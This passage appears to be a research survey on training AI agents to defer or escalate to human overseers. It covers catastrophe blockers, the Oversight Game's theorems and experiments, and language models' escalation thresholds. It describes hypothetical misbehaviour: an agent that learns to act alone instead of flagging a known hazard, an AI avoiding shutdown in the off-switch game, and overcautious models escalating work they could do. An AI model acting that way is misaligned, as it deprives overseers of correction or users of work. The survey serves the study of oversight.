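Joshi and colleagues tried a simpler design that adds deferring to the list of actions. It did badly, scoring 3.0 on the artificial problem and never deferring in the diabetes test. But its deferrals were permanent and the program had no information about what the expert would do, so the result is weak evidence about a policy that can hand over single decisions.

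### Imitating the overseer's blocks

SLTD needs a reward for the task itself, and the Q-learning version needs the designer to set numerical penalties for questions and errors. If the overseer has already shown which actions they would stop, a program can learn directly from those examples to predict which other actions they would stop.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to take over from a human overseer in two Atari games. They defined a catastrophe in each game, such as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A person watched a new agent play, blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect, and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained the classifier, called the *Blocker*, to predict from the game screen and the proposed action whether the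 person would have blocked it. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training.

With the Blocker in place, the agents had no catastrophes in either game, compared with more than 10,000 in each without oversight. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the penalty but without blocking. These agents had fewer catastrophes as training went on, but never stopped having them. Once an agent avoids an action, it gets no new examples of why the action is bad, so its neural network gradually forgets and the agent tries the action again. The Blocker doesn't have this problem, because it stops learning before it takes over. This supports keeping the deference policy separate from a task policy that is still changing.

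The saving in human time was large, and the paper may understate it. Labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, so at that rate supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 500 hours. Saunders and colleagues estimate 125 hours, but 125 is the ratio of total frames to labelled frames.

The Blocker would become a deference policy if it sent the actions it flags to a person instead of replacing them. It would probably ask too often, because its threshold ignores the burden of answering each question. It would also copy the overseer's good and bad habits. These games were an easy case because the catastrophes were simple and the person could anticipate them. Saunders and colleagues also note that as the agent improves, the Blocker faces new situations that its training data may not cover.

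### Rewarding a manager for the result

A program can also learn whom to put in charge from how the task turns out, without copying anyone's decisions. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, 2024) trains such a program, called a manager, to assign control of a simulated car to either a human driver or an automated one. Both already know how to drive, and the manager doesn't teach them. The chosen driver stays in control until the car breaks a constraint, for example by speeding or getting too close to another vehicle. The manager then chooses again, and may keep the same driver.

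At the end of the trip, every choice the manager made receives the same reward:

*R* = (1 if the car reached its goal, otherwise 0) − tanh(*δ* × Σ *ρ* × *c*)

The sum runs over the types of violation. For each type, *ρ* is how often it occurred and *c* is how much it matters, while *δ* scales the total. The tanh function keeps the penalty below 1, so a successful trip always scores above 0 and a failed one never does. The manager therefore can't gain by giving up the goal to avoid violations.

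Fuchs reports that in some cases the team performed up to about 187% as well as its better driver. The gains came in teams whose drivers were more evenly matched. The manager learned to recognise when one driver was much better than the other.

This manager is penalised for violations, whoever is driving, but not for using the human, so it could leave a careful human driver at the wheel for the whole trip. A deference policy would need an extra penalty for human control. The manager also doesn't learn when to decide who drives, because the written constraints determine that. If the constraint is the speed limit, the manager can't hand over control until the car is already speeding.

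### Asking people whether the handover was needed

In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan argue that a program that imitates human interventions copies the mistakes of people who are tired, distracted or too cautious. In one of their driving examples, a program trained to predict interventions was likely to call for help at a safe moment, which they attribute to overcautious drivers in its data. Their method, AGSA, has the program request help first and then asks the person to judge the request.

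A *gating agent* decides at each step whether the learning agent or the person should have control. When it calls the person in, they say whether the situation deserved an intervention, take the controls for a few steps, and say whether this stretch went better than their previous one. A model trained on these comparisons estimates how good any step is. The gating agent's reward is the person's judgment of whether the intervention was deserved, plus a small multiple of the model's estimates. The learning agent is rewarded as in RLIF, with handovers in place of takeovers, but it never trains on the person's steering.

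Xue and colleagues tested AGSA on a driving simulator with college students who had little or no experience with it. They added random delays and bursts of speed to make the students' control less reliable. AGSA needed a person's attention for 7,900 training steps, while RLIF needed it for all 20,000. The car trained with AGSA then completed 40% of test drives without help, compared with 19% for RLIF. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration required at 1.6 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF. But the AGSA car collided or left the road more often on the test drives, with a count of 5.8 against 3.9 for RLIF.

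In simulated walking and running tasks, the researchers replaced the gating agent with one that imitated interventions and left everything else the same. They also removed each kind of feedback in turn. They averaged the scores over simulated overseers at three skill levels.

| Gating agent | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| Imitates interventions | 90 | 6 | 77 |
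| No verdicts on handovers | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| No comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |

Imitation was nearly as good on the hopper but failed on the walker. The verdicts on handovers, the most distinctive part of the method, helped less than the comparisons. However, those comparisons came from the simulator's true reward, which is better information than a person could give.

The person can report a needless deferral but not a missed one, because they give a verdict only after the gating agent has called them in. The gating agent can learn about missed deferrals only indirectly, from the model's estimates for the steps the learning agent takes alone.

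### When the task policy keeps improving

In AGSA, the task policy learns at the same time as the gating agent, so a request that made sense early in training may be unnecessary later. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* trains both policies in two stages. The method first learns from recordings of a person driving alone, which is safe because the machine never drives. But those recordings can't show how people drive when control keeps switching between them and the machine, which adds mental effort and may make them drive worse. In the second stage, the human and machine share control, and both policies continue to train on the results.

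At each step, the deference policy (the *triage policy* in the paper) compares the expected total penalty of giving control to the human with that of giving it to the machine. Each total combines a penalty for giving that party control with the expected penalties from everything that follows. The policy usually picks the party with the lower total and occasionally explores, as in the Q-learning version. In a simulated driving task, the trained pair did better than several alternatives. The people were also simulated, so the experiment can't confirm that the second stage captures how switching affects a real driver. The method also doesn't cover people who adapt to the machine over time.

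In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), a program takes over most of the overseer's work while a robot arm learns. The program, called an intervention agent, chooses who controls the arm for the next stretch of time. It has three options:

- the robot's own policy, which is still learning;
- *trajectory correction*, which steers the arm back to a point on a recorded successful attempt;
- *CodePolicy*, which carries out a plan of movements and grips based on where the camera locates the objects.

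The intervention agent therefore decides when to step in, what kind of correction to make and when to give control back. It learns by a form of Q-learning, with this reward for each stretch:

*R* = task reward − charge for calling a helper − charge for time

The penalty for using a helper is zero when the robot's own policy is in control. The robot trains its policy on all its experience, including periods when a helper is in control.

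The helpers work well from the start and the robot's policy doesn't, so the intervention agent could easily learn to rely on the helpers and never get data showing that the robot has improved. The designers therefore reserve periods in which the robot must work unaided. The robot passes if it makes enough progress compared with the recorded attempt without straying too far from it. The periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot strays or a safety stop occurs. The exploration step in Q-learning serves the same purpose, but a single random step gives little evidence of whether a robot can insert a plug.

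The researchers tested the system on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A person could take over at any time.

| Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The robot still needed a lot of help, but little of it came from people. One of the helpers or a person had control for 56% of training steps. On a ring-moving task, the share of time that the robot's own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

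Choosing a controller at random, with fixed odds, reduced success from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Removing CodePolicy reduced success to zero on both tasks. The helpers therefore seem to matter more than learning when to call them. The researchers didn't test the system without the unaided periods, so it is unknown how much those periods contribute.

The 0.8% figure measures how often a person had the controls, but not how long they had to watch. The intervention agent can't call a person because human control isn't one of its options, so someone still has to watch for unsafe situations, which arose mostly early in training. To make the agent a full deference policy, the designers would have to add human control as a fourth option with its own penalty.

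### A fixed budget of human attention

A penalty for each question is hard to set when the real limit is the number of people available to answer. A support team may be able to answer 100 questions a day, regardless of the penalty. The designer can instead state that limit as a constraint and have the program find the best policy within it.

In the 1,000-task example, a budget of 100 questions covers half of the unusual tasks. The lowest possible total loss is then 460, compared with 360 for the full 200 questions and 560 for none. One way to find a policy that fits the budget is to raise the penalty for each question until the agent asks few enough. In this example, the agent asks about all 200 unusual tasks when the penalty is below 2 and none of them when it is above 2. At exactly 2, asking and not asking are equally good, so the agent has to pick its 100 at random. Real tasks differ more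 in risk, so a higher penalty would usually remove the least valuable questions first.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, put the limit on asking directly into the optimisation. Their program may consult a person for at most a share *δ* of its running time, discounted so that later time counts for less. In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The physician knows the patient's mood and financial situation, which the program has no access to.

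This physician's decisions earn a total reward of about 4,600, compared with 12,100 for choosing at random. The program alone reaches 12,200. If it can see the physician's decision at every visit, it reaches 19,700 by always doing the opposite. The decisions carry information because they depend on facts the program can't observe, but a program that only compared its own accuracy with the physician's would never ask for them.

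| Limit on consulting | Total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 13,000 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,600 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,700 | 88% |

In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, the gain is roughly proportional to the budget because seeing the physician's decision raises the chance of a good result by 30 percentage points at every visit, so no visit is a better use of the budget than another. In the 1,000-task example, though, a budget of 20% is enough for the whole gain if the agent can tell which tasks are unusual.

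If the limit applies to the average share, the agent can also exceed it during busy periods. If the limit is a strict count, the state has to include the number of questions left so that the agent can learn to keep some for later. Suppose it has one question left and two tasks to go, with the same costs as before. The first task has a 15% chance of error, so asking saves 0.5 on average. The second is equally likely to be routine or to have a 40% chance of error, in which case asking would save 3. Keeping the question for the second task is therefore worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should act alone on the first, even though its risk is above the usual 10% threshold.

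## Agent and overseer learning together

The deference policies described so far learn to fit an overseer whose habits mostly stay the same, but real overseers adjust to what the agent does. An overseer who gets a question about every file may stop reading the questions, and one whose agent has just booked the wrong flights may start checking everything. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) therefore models the agent and the overseer as two players who both learn from the results of their combined choices.

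### The rules of the game

At each step, a frozen task policy proposes an action. The agent chooses *play*, to carry out the proposal, or *ask*. At the same time, the overseer chooses *trust* or *oversee* without knowing the agent's choice. A correction happens only when the agent asks and the overseer oversees.

| Agent | Overseer | What happens | Penalties for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Trust | The proposed action goes ahead | None |
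| Play | Oversee | The proposed action goes ahead | Overseeing |
| Ask | Trust | The proposed action goes ahead | Asking |
| Ask | Oversee | The overseer decides what to do | Asking and overseeing |

In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward:

*R* = −*λ* × (1 if an unsafe action goes ahead) − *c*(ask) × (1 if the agent asks) − *c*(oversee) × (1 if the overseer oversees)

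The designer sets the three penalties and specifies which actions are unsafe in each state. One of the two experiments also adds a small penalty for each step, and the other adds a large reward for completing the task.

This resembles the earlier rule for when to ask, except that the burden of a question now has two parts. If the proposal has probability *p* of being unsafe and a review always prevents the harm, asking and overseeing are worth it together when *p* × *λ* > *c*(ask) + *c*(oversee). But neither player can get the benefit alone. Take a decision from one of the experiments, with an 80% chance of a penalty of 40 and a penalty of 3 each for asking and overseeing. Leaving later steps aside, both players can expect these rewards:

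| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

The best outcome is −6. However, if the agent is playing and the overseer is trusting, either player would make the outcome 3 points worse by switching alone. A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing alone, and this game has a good one and a bad one.

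### One score for both players

Overman and Bayati's guarantees apply to a *Markov potential game*. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the current state and the players' choices. It is also a potential game if a single score, *Φ*, tracks both players' incentives: whenever one player changes policy and the other doesn't, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as *Φ*. (The potentials in Wu and colleagues' proof were numbers for states, while *Φ* depends on both players' policies.)

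Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, show that this lets each player's total be split in two:

- *V*(agent) = *Φ* + *U*(agent), where *U*(agent) depends only on the overseer's policy.
- *V*(overseer) = *Φ* + *U*(overseer), where *U*(overseer) depends only on the agent's policy.

Each player can raise their own total only by raising *Φ*, but the same change may raise or lower the other player's *U*. If both players have the same reward, *Φ* is the expected total of that reward, and both *U* terms are zero.

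Leonardos and colleagues also prove that such players can learn separately. Each runs *policy gradient*, a method that makes a choice more likely when it tends to lead to more reward, and the pair ends up close to a Nash equilibrium. When the players learn from sampled experience, the number of updates needed grows at most in proportion to 1/*ε*⁶, where *ε* is the most that either player could still gain by changing strategy alone. Halving *ε* multiplies that limit by 64.

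The result doesn't specify which equilibrium they reach, and Leonardos and colleagues note that different equilibria can have different values. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates the problem with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can settle for a hare alone. Agents trained by policy gradient can both end up hunting hares. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes that noisy, independent learners tend towards the equilibrium that is less risky when each is unsure what the other will do, even if another equilibrium has higher rewards.

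In the example above, the less risky equilibrium is also the better one. Asking is better for the agent than acting alone if the chance that the overseer oversees exceeds 3/32, or about 9%. Likewise, overseeing is better for the overseer if the chance that the agent asks exceeds 3/32. Two learners who start by choosing at random are far above this threshold. An agent paired with someone who approves almost everything without looking might be below it, and would then learn to act alone.

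### Three theorems and what they assume

The first theorem concerns an agent that stops asking in some state while the overseer's policy stays fixed. If the change doesn't lower the agent's expected total, it doesn't lower the overseer's either. The theorem assumes a Markov potential game. It also assumes that *U*(overseer) doesn't fall when the agent switches from ask to play, which Overman and Bayati call the *ask-burden assumption*.

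The proof relies on the agent's policy not affecting *U*(agent), so any change in the agent's total equals the change in *Φ*. The overseer's total changes by the same amount plus the change in *U*(overseer), and neither change is negative.

When the agent and overseer share one reward, their totals are the same, so any change that raises one also raises the other, and this needs no further proof. The guarantee then depends entirely on whether the designer's reward matches what the overseer cares about.

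The ask-burden assumption matters when the rewards differ. Suppose a traveller enjoys choosing hotels, and being consulted is worth 5 to them. If the agent gains 2 by no longer asking, *Φ* rises by 2 and *U*(overseer) falls by 5, so the traveller is 3 worse off overall. The assumption excludes this case, so an agent can't gain from a missed deferral that harms the overseer. However, the agent may still gain 2 from a needless question that leaves the overseer 3 worse off.

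Overman and Bayati describe one arrangement that meets the assumption even though the agent and overseer have different rewards. The overseer can correct the agent only by shutting it down, only the overseer bears the burden of questions, and every proposed action is worth at least as much to the overseer as to the agent. The last condition excludes the most worrying case, where an action is worth, say, 10 to the agent and −50 to the overseer. The agent then gains by not asking, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

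The second theorem assumes a shared reward and at least one pair of policies that never lets an unsafe action through. It concerns a safe pair with the lowest expected penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem shows that this pair is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce those penalties by changing its policy alone without making the pair unsafe. The pair is safe and needs the least supervision by definition, and the theorem doesn't establish that training will find it.

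Overman and Bayati also give a condition under which the reward itself should make the best pair safe:

*λ* > [*c*(ask) + *c*(oversee)] / [(1 − *γ*) × *η*]

Here *η* is the lowest probability of a violation under any pair that isn't safe. With asking and overseeing at 0.1 each and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 50 is large enough only if *η* exceeds 40%. But policy gradient trains policies that choose partly at random, and these can have an arbitrarily small chance of a violation, so *η* has no positive lower bound among them. The proof also counts every violation at its full penalty, although discounting reduces the penalty for later ones.

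The third theorem bounds the task reward lost to supervision. If each correction reduces the expected task reward by at most *ε*, compared with following the task policy, the total loss is at most *ε* / (1 − *γ*). This bound can be loose. With *ε* = 0.1 and *γ* = 0.99, it is 10, the whole reward for reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's gridworld. If the only correction is a shutdown, the assumption holds only where stopping yields nearly as much expected task reward as continuing.

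### When the rewards differ slightly

An overseer and an agent will rarely have identical rewards, if only because the overseer does the reviewing. Two weaker guarantees apply when their rewards differ slightly, and neither depends on the ask-burden assumption.

If the agent's and overseer's expected totals never differ by more than *δ*, an agent that gains more than 2*δ* by playing instead of asking also benefits the overseer. With *δ* = 2, a gain of 5 ensures that the overseer benefits, but a gain of 3 could leave the overseer up to 1 worse off.

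The other guarantee divides each player's reward into a shared part and a private part of at most *κ* per step. If the agent gains by switching to play, the overseer loses at most 4*κ* / (1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. This limit grows quickly as *γ* approaches 1, because the private differences can add up over many steps. With *κ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.99, it is 200.

### The gridworld

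Overman and Bayati first tried the game on a grid of 10 by 12 squares. They trained a task policy to walk along dirt corridors to a goal, then froze it and put lava in three places on the corridors. The frozen policy walked through all three. The agent and overseer, both simple programs, had to learn when to interrupt it. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

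Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 of 5,000 training updates. The players intervened on about half of the steps at first and settled at 28.2%. They intervened near the lava and let the task policy act alone elsewhere. They also learned to intervene early, starting on the third step, because continuing down the corridor would have led to lava later.

Part of the 28.2% comes from the overseer's limited skill. Overman and Bayati assumed an overseer who recognises danger but doesn't know the best alternative, so each correction was a random safe move. When one of these moves sent the walker left, the task policy brought it back to the right, and the agent had to ask again. An overseer who knew the way round would probably have had to intervene less often.

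In a variant, only the agent was penalized for asking (0.05) and only the overseer for overseeing (0.5). The pair still learned to avoid all the lava. The agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer oversaw on about 32%, so at least a fifth of the questions went unreviewed. These private penalties correspond to *κ* = 0.5, for which the theorem's guarantee would allow a loss of 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so the theorem does little to explain the good result.

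The players learned where the lava was by entering it during training. That is harmless in a simulation, but an agent that handles payments would need to train in one or on records of past harm. The players also stored a separate choice for each square, so nothing they learned would carry over to another map.

### Two language models and 144 tasks

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants work with simulated email accounts, payment services and other tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a chart of about ten states. Most were routine, but two or three were *risky states*, where the agent might misread an incomplete instruction and cause harm. If the agent went ahead in a risky state without a review, it had a 70% to 95% chance of a penalty between 18 and 50. Completing the task earned 30, and stopping because of a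 risk earned between 3 and 9. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3.

In one scenario, a user hosting a party at 8 p.m. wants the agent to use a smart lock to let in everyone invited by email. The agent has to decide which emails count as invitations and when the guests' access should end.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | about −18 |
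| Ask and oversee at the two risky states | about 11 |

Overman and Bayati give about 21 for the last strategy, selective asking. But they subtract only 6 for two reviews that each carry a penalty of 6, and they leave out the 30% chance that the first review ends the task. Counting both penalties and the chance of ending early, as they do for the strategy of always asking, gives between 10.5 and 12.6. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three.

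Both players ran on Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30.5 billion parameters. They shared the frozen model, and each had its own small set of added, trainable weights. Overman and Bayati trained the players on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to 8.4.

| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' rates at the start | about 85% | 40–50% |
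| Agent asks after training | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Overseer oversees after training | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Before training, the agent asked in most of the risky states. Training made it slightly more likely to ask there and much less likely to ask in safe states. The share of safe states in which it asked varied more between runs, from 0% to 19.3%. Overman and Bayati call these ten runs "successful", so other runs may have failed.

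### How much the prompts give away

The prompts, printed in Appendix B of *The Oversight Game*, make the high starting rates less surprising. The agent's instructions are to ask when the task is ambiguous, when the action could be risky or irreversible, or when it is unsure what the user meant. The overseer's instructions are similar. Each model therefore starts with a written rule, and training teaches it to apply that rule more precisely.

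The prompts also describe the current state. As Overman and Bayati say, these descriptions carry no explicit risk labels, but they can still make the answer obvious. A safe state in the smart-lock scenario reads "Search Gmail for invitation email". A risky one tells the agent to set an appropriate access duration and adds, "User said 'tonight starting 8PM' but no end time." An agent working with a real lock would have to notice by itself that the end time was missing. Here, Claude Opus 4.5 had already found the gap and written it into the prompt. The 30 test scenarios went through the same process, so they can't show whether the agent would find such gaps in an ordinary task.

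The agent reads the description and answers with one word, PLAY or ASK, so this test doesn't involve tool use either. In Pochampally's tests, models stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged an action without taking it, so the 99.4% may not hold for an agent carrying out tasks. A comparison with a keyword rule would also help, since phrases such as "but no end time" might be enough to identify many of the risky states.

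Another simplification is that the training method credits each choice only with the reward from that step, rescaled against the other rewards in the batch. This works in these scenarios because the penalty for a bad decision is immediate. An agent trained this way would not learn to ask before buying flights if the wrong dates were discovered only at the hotel step. Leonardos and colleagues' result about reaching an equilibrium applies to players who maximise their total reward over the whole task, so it doesn't cover this training.

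### An overseer who always succeeds

No person took part in either experiment, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The overseer was nearly a copy of the agent, with the same underlying model, the same reward and the same description of each state. Two such players can coordinate easily because they tend to detect the same risks. A human overseer may be looking at something else, know less about the software and have other reasons to save time.

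The 99.8% also measures only how often the overseer chose to review, since the simulation guaranteed that a review would prevent the violation. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that real reviews are less reliable. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output of AI agents, but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed silent defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

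An overseer's *catch rate* is the share of the agent's mistakes that the overseer notices and corrects. In the smart-lock scenario, the decision about which guests to admit carries an expected penalty of 32, so a review with a penalty of 6 is worthwhile if the catch rate is above about 19%. If the catch rate is 25%, the best policy is still to ask and oversee, and both players' rates of doing so could be close to 100%. But 60% of these decisions would do harm, compared with 80% without a review.

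The reward in these experiments comes from a specification of unsafe actions rather than a log of corrections. This is necessary because the overseer in this game can correct the agent only when the agent asks. An agent trained on the intervention reward would lose no reward by acting alone, so it would learn never to ask. Training an agent on this game outside a simulation therefore requires a record of harm that doesn't depend on the agent asking the overseer.

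It also requires an agent that is willing to ask, because the overseer cannot override one that chooses to play instead. The same limit applies to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an earlier model in which a robot may let a human switch it off. Overman and Bayati recover that model as a special case of their game. In RLIF, by contrast, the person can take the controls at any time. Overman and Bayati present their game as a way to get a cooperative agent to defer, and as a complement to controls for agents that might try to evade supervision.

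### A robot that knows more than its operator

Both players in the Oversight Game know the state they are in. In practice, the agent has often examined something that the overseer hasn't, while the overseer has a better understanding of their own preferences. Tong includes both gaps in knowledge in a simplified version of the game and works through the example of the warehouse robot mentioned earlier. The robot plans to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator can't see from the floor.

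| Outcome | Value to the operator | Chance if the shelf is failing | Chance if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| The item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | 200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30% faster | 500 | 0% | 80% |

The plan is worth −840 on average if the shelf is failing and 430 if it is sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is failing, so she estimates the plan's value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Since this is positive, she would let the robot go ahead. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a failing shelf above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

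Now suppose the operator doesn't treat a question as evidence about the shelf. If the robot asks, she relies on her own estimate of 49 and approves the plan. Asking costs 100 and changes nothing, so the robot's best choice is to go ahead without asking, even though it knows the plan is dangerous and has the same goal as she does.

The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it holds the overseer's policy fixed. As long as the operator approves everything, not asking is better for both of them. They are in the bad equilibrium, where the agent plays and the operator trusts. Private information can cause trouble even when the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play.

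Tong points out that the warehouse problem also arises in software. A coding agent may discover that a planned change to a login system will expose a hidden bug, while the executive who approves the change knows only that it should make the system faster.

### Making a request for review credible

The remedy is a shared understanding that the robot asks if, and only if, it has found a hazard. When it asks, the operator knows that the shelf is failing, so her estimate drops from 49 to −840 and she stops the robot. Her initial 30% no longer affects the decision.

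The robot puts the chance that this operator minds the risk at 50%. When the shelf is failing, a question saves 420 on average, minus 100 for asking, for a net gain of 320. Shelves fail in 30% of cases, so the convention is worth 96 per task on average. The only remaining threshold is the earlier one of about 12% for the chance that the operator minds.

Without such a convention, the operator can still learn from experience, but she may need to see accidents first. In this example a sound shelf never leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item, so one accident proves the shelf is unsound. She learns more slowly from weaker evidence. Suppose she starts at 5%, and each result raises the logarithm of her odds by 0.1 on average. Tong's formula then implies at least 23 dangerous attempts, on average, before she would step in.

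The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects her to approve the plan. Tong considers an operator who understands the convention but takes a question into account only from the next round. The first question doesn't prevent the first accident, but she stops the robot from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking beats always acting alone if the chance that she minds is above 13%. Tong doesn't work out the best mix of waiting and asking, or what happens when each action changes the state for the next one. The analysis is mathematical and doesn't test trained agents or human participants.

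How strictly the robot must keep to the convention depends on how much the operator initially trusted it. In the original example, she is close to stepping in anyway. If the robot asks about every failing shelf, it could also ask about up to 84% of the sound ones, and a question would still raise her estimate above 34%. If her estimate started at 5%, the robot could ask about only 10% of the sound shelves before she began to approve everything again. Needless deferrals waste time and can also make the necessary questions ineffective.

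A penalty for each question can help keep questions informative. At the rates from the language-model experiment, about 89% of the agent's questions would concern a risky state in a scenario with two risky states and six safe ones. In the run with the most needless questions, about 63% would. A person who knew these figures would have good reason to read each question carefully, but Overman and Bayati's overseer didn't need that information because it read the same description of the risk as the agent.

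## Training language-model agents to escalate

An agent built on a language model can't learn a separate choice for each state, as the players in the gridworld did for each square, because its state is a long text, containing the user's request, the tool calls so far and their results, that will almost never occur twice. Its actions are tool calls, such as a command that deletes a file, and every call it makes without asking is a decision not to escalate (the usual word for deferring in this research). It also starts with habits from earlier training, unlike a Q-learning program whose estimates all start at 0, and it has to judge its own chance of error, *p*, from the text.

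### How cautious models are before training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these habits in eight language models from four families. They built five tasks from records of human decisions, in which the model had to predict:

- whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer would rate higher
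- whom a person would want a self-driving car to save in an accident

After making its prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. Most prompts included a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to measure how the escalation rate changed with accuracy. They call the accuracy at which a model escalates half the time its *implicit threshold*.

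The best threshold is 1 − *c* / *L*, so each implicit threshold suits a particular ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of human labour. The last column gives that ratio.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Suitable *L* / *c* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
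| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

In the example of 1,000 tasks, an error is ten times as bad as a question, so the right threshold is 90%. GPT-5-nano's threshold is close to that, but GPT-5-mini would usually act alone on the unusual tasks, where its accuracy would be 80%. A threshold over 100% means the model would probably escalate even a task it was certain to get right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A developer therefore has to measure each model's threshold before relying on the model. These thresholds are only summaries, since they come from fitting a straight line to escalation rates that didn't always fall steadily as accuracy rose.

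DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although their actual average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan cases and 27 points too high in one set of Wikipedia comments. An agent like this would escalate needlessly on loans and miss its own mistakes on comments.

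The six models tested on the accident dilemmas, by contrast, escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and the hint made little difference. This is reasonable for questions that have no agreed answer.

### Teaching the cost rule

The simplest way to change a model's escalation threshold is to state in the prompt how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. They also tried giving the models more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between implementing and escalating.

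| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, stating the costs has no effect by itself. That is roughly true of Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points. More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model made better predictions but also escalated less. The results with more reasoning are less certain because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

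Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that convert the accuracy given in the hint to an error rate and multiply it by the cost ratio. If the accuracy is 70% and the ratio is 4, the result is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the escalation cost of 1, so the model should escalate. The training examples covered hotels, loans and comments, with ratios from 2 to 50. Afterwards the model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which it had never trained on.

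Without the hint, however, the model's accuracy fell to about 84% on the two tasks the researchers checked. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. Guesses in this range lead to nearly the same decisions: the model acts if the ratio is 2 or 4 and escalates if it is 8 or more. These decisions are usually right when the ratio is very low or very high, but at a ratio of 4 the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

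So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that a tool could supply the accuracy figure in real use. That is plausible for loans, where a lender can draw on thousands of past cases, but an agent deciding which emails count as party invitations has no such figure. The training also used no corrections, because the formula determined the right choices.

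### Estimating the chance of success while working

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* focuses on estimating whether a language model will answer correctly. In the paper, a junior model hands tasks to a larger senior model rather than to a human. While the junior model writes its answer, a program keeps updating *b*, the estimated probability that the finished answer will be correct.

The program updates *b* using signals such as how evenly the junior spreads its probability over possible next words. An even spread suggests uncertainty, but a model can also be confident and wrong. The program therefore uses earlier answers, each marked right or wrong, to learn how common each signal is in the two groups. Suppose *b* is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next signal is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1 and *b* falls to 43%. A second such signal reduces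 it to 27%.

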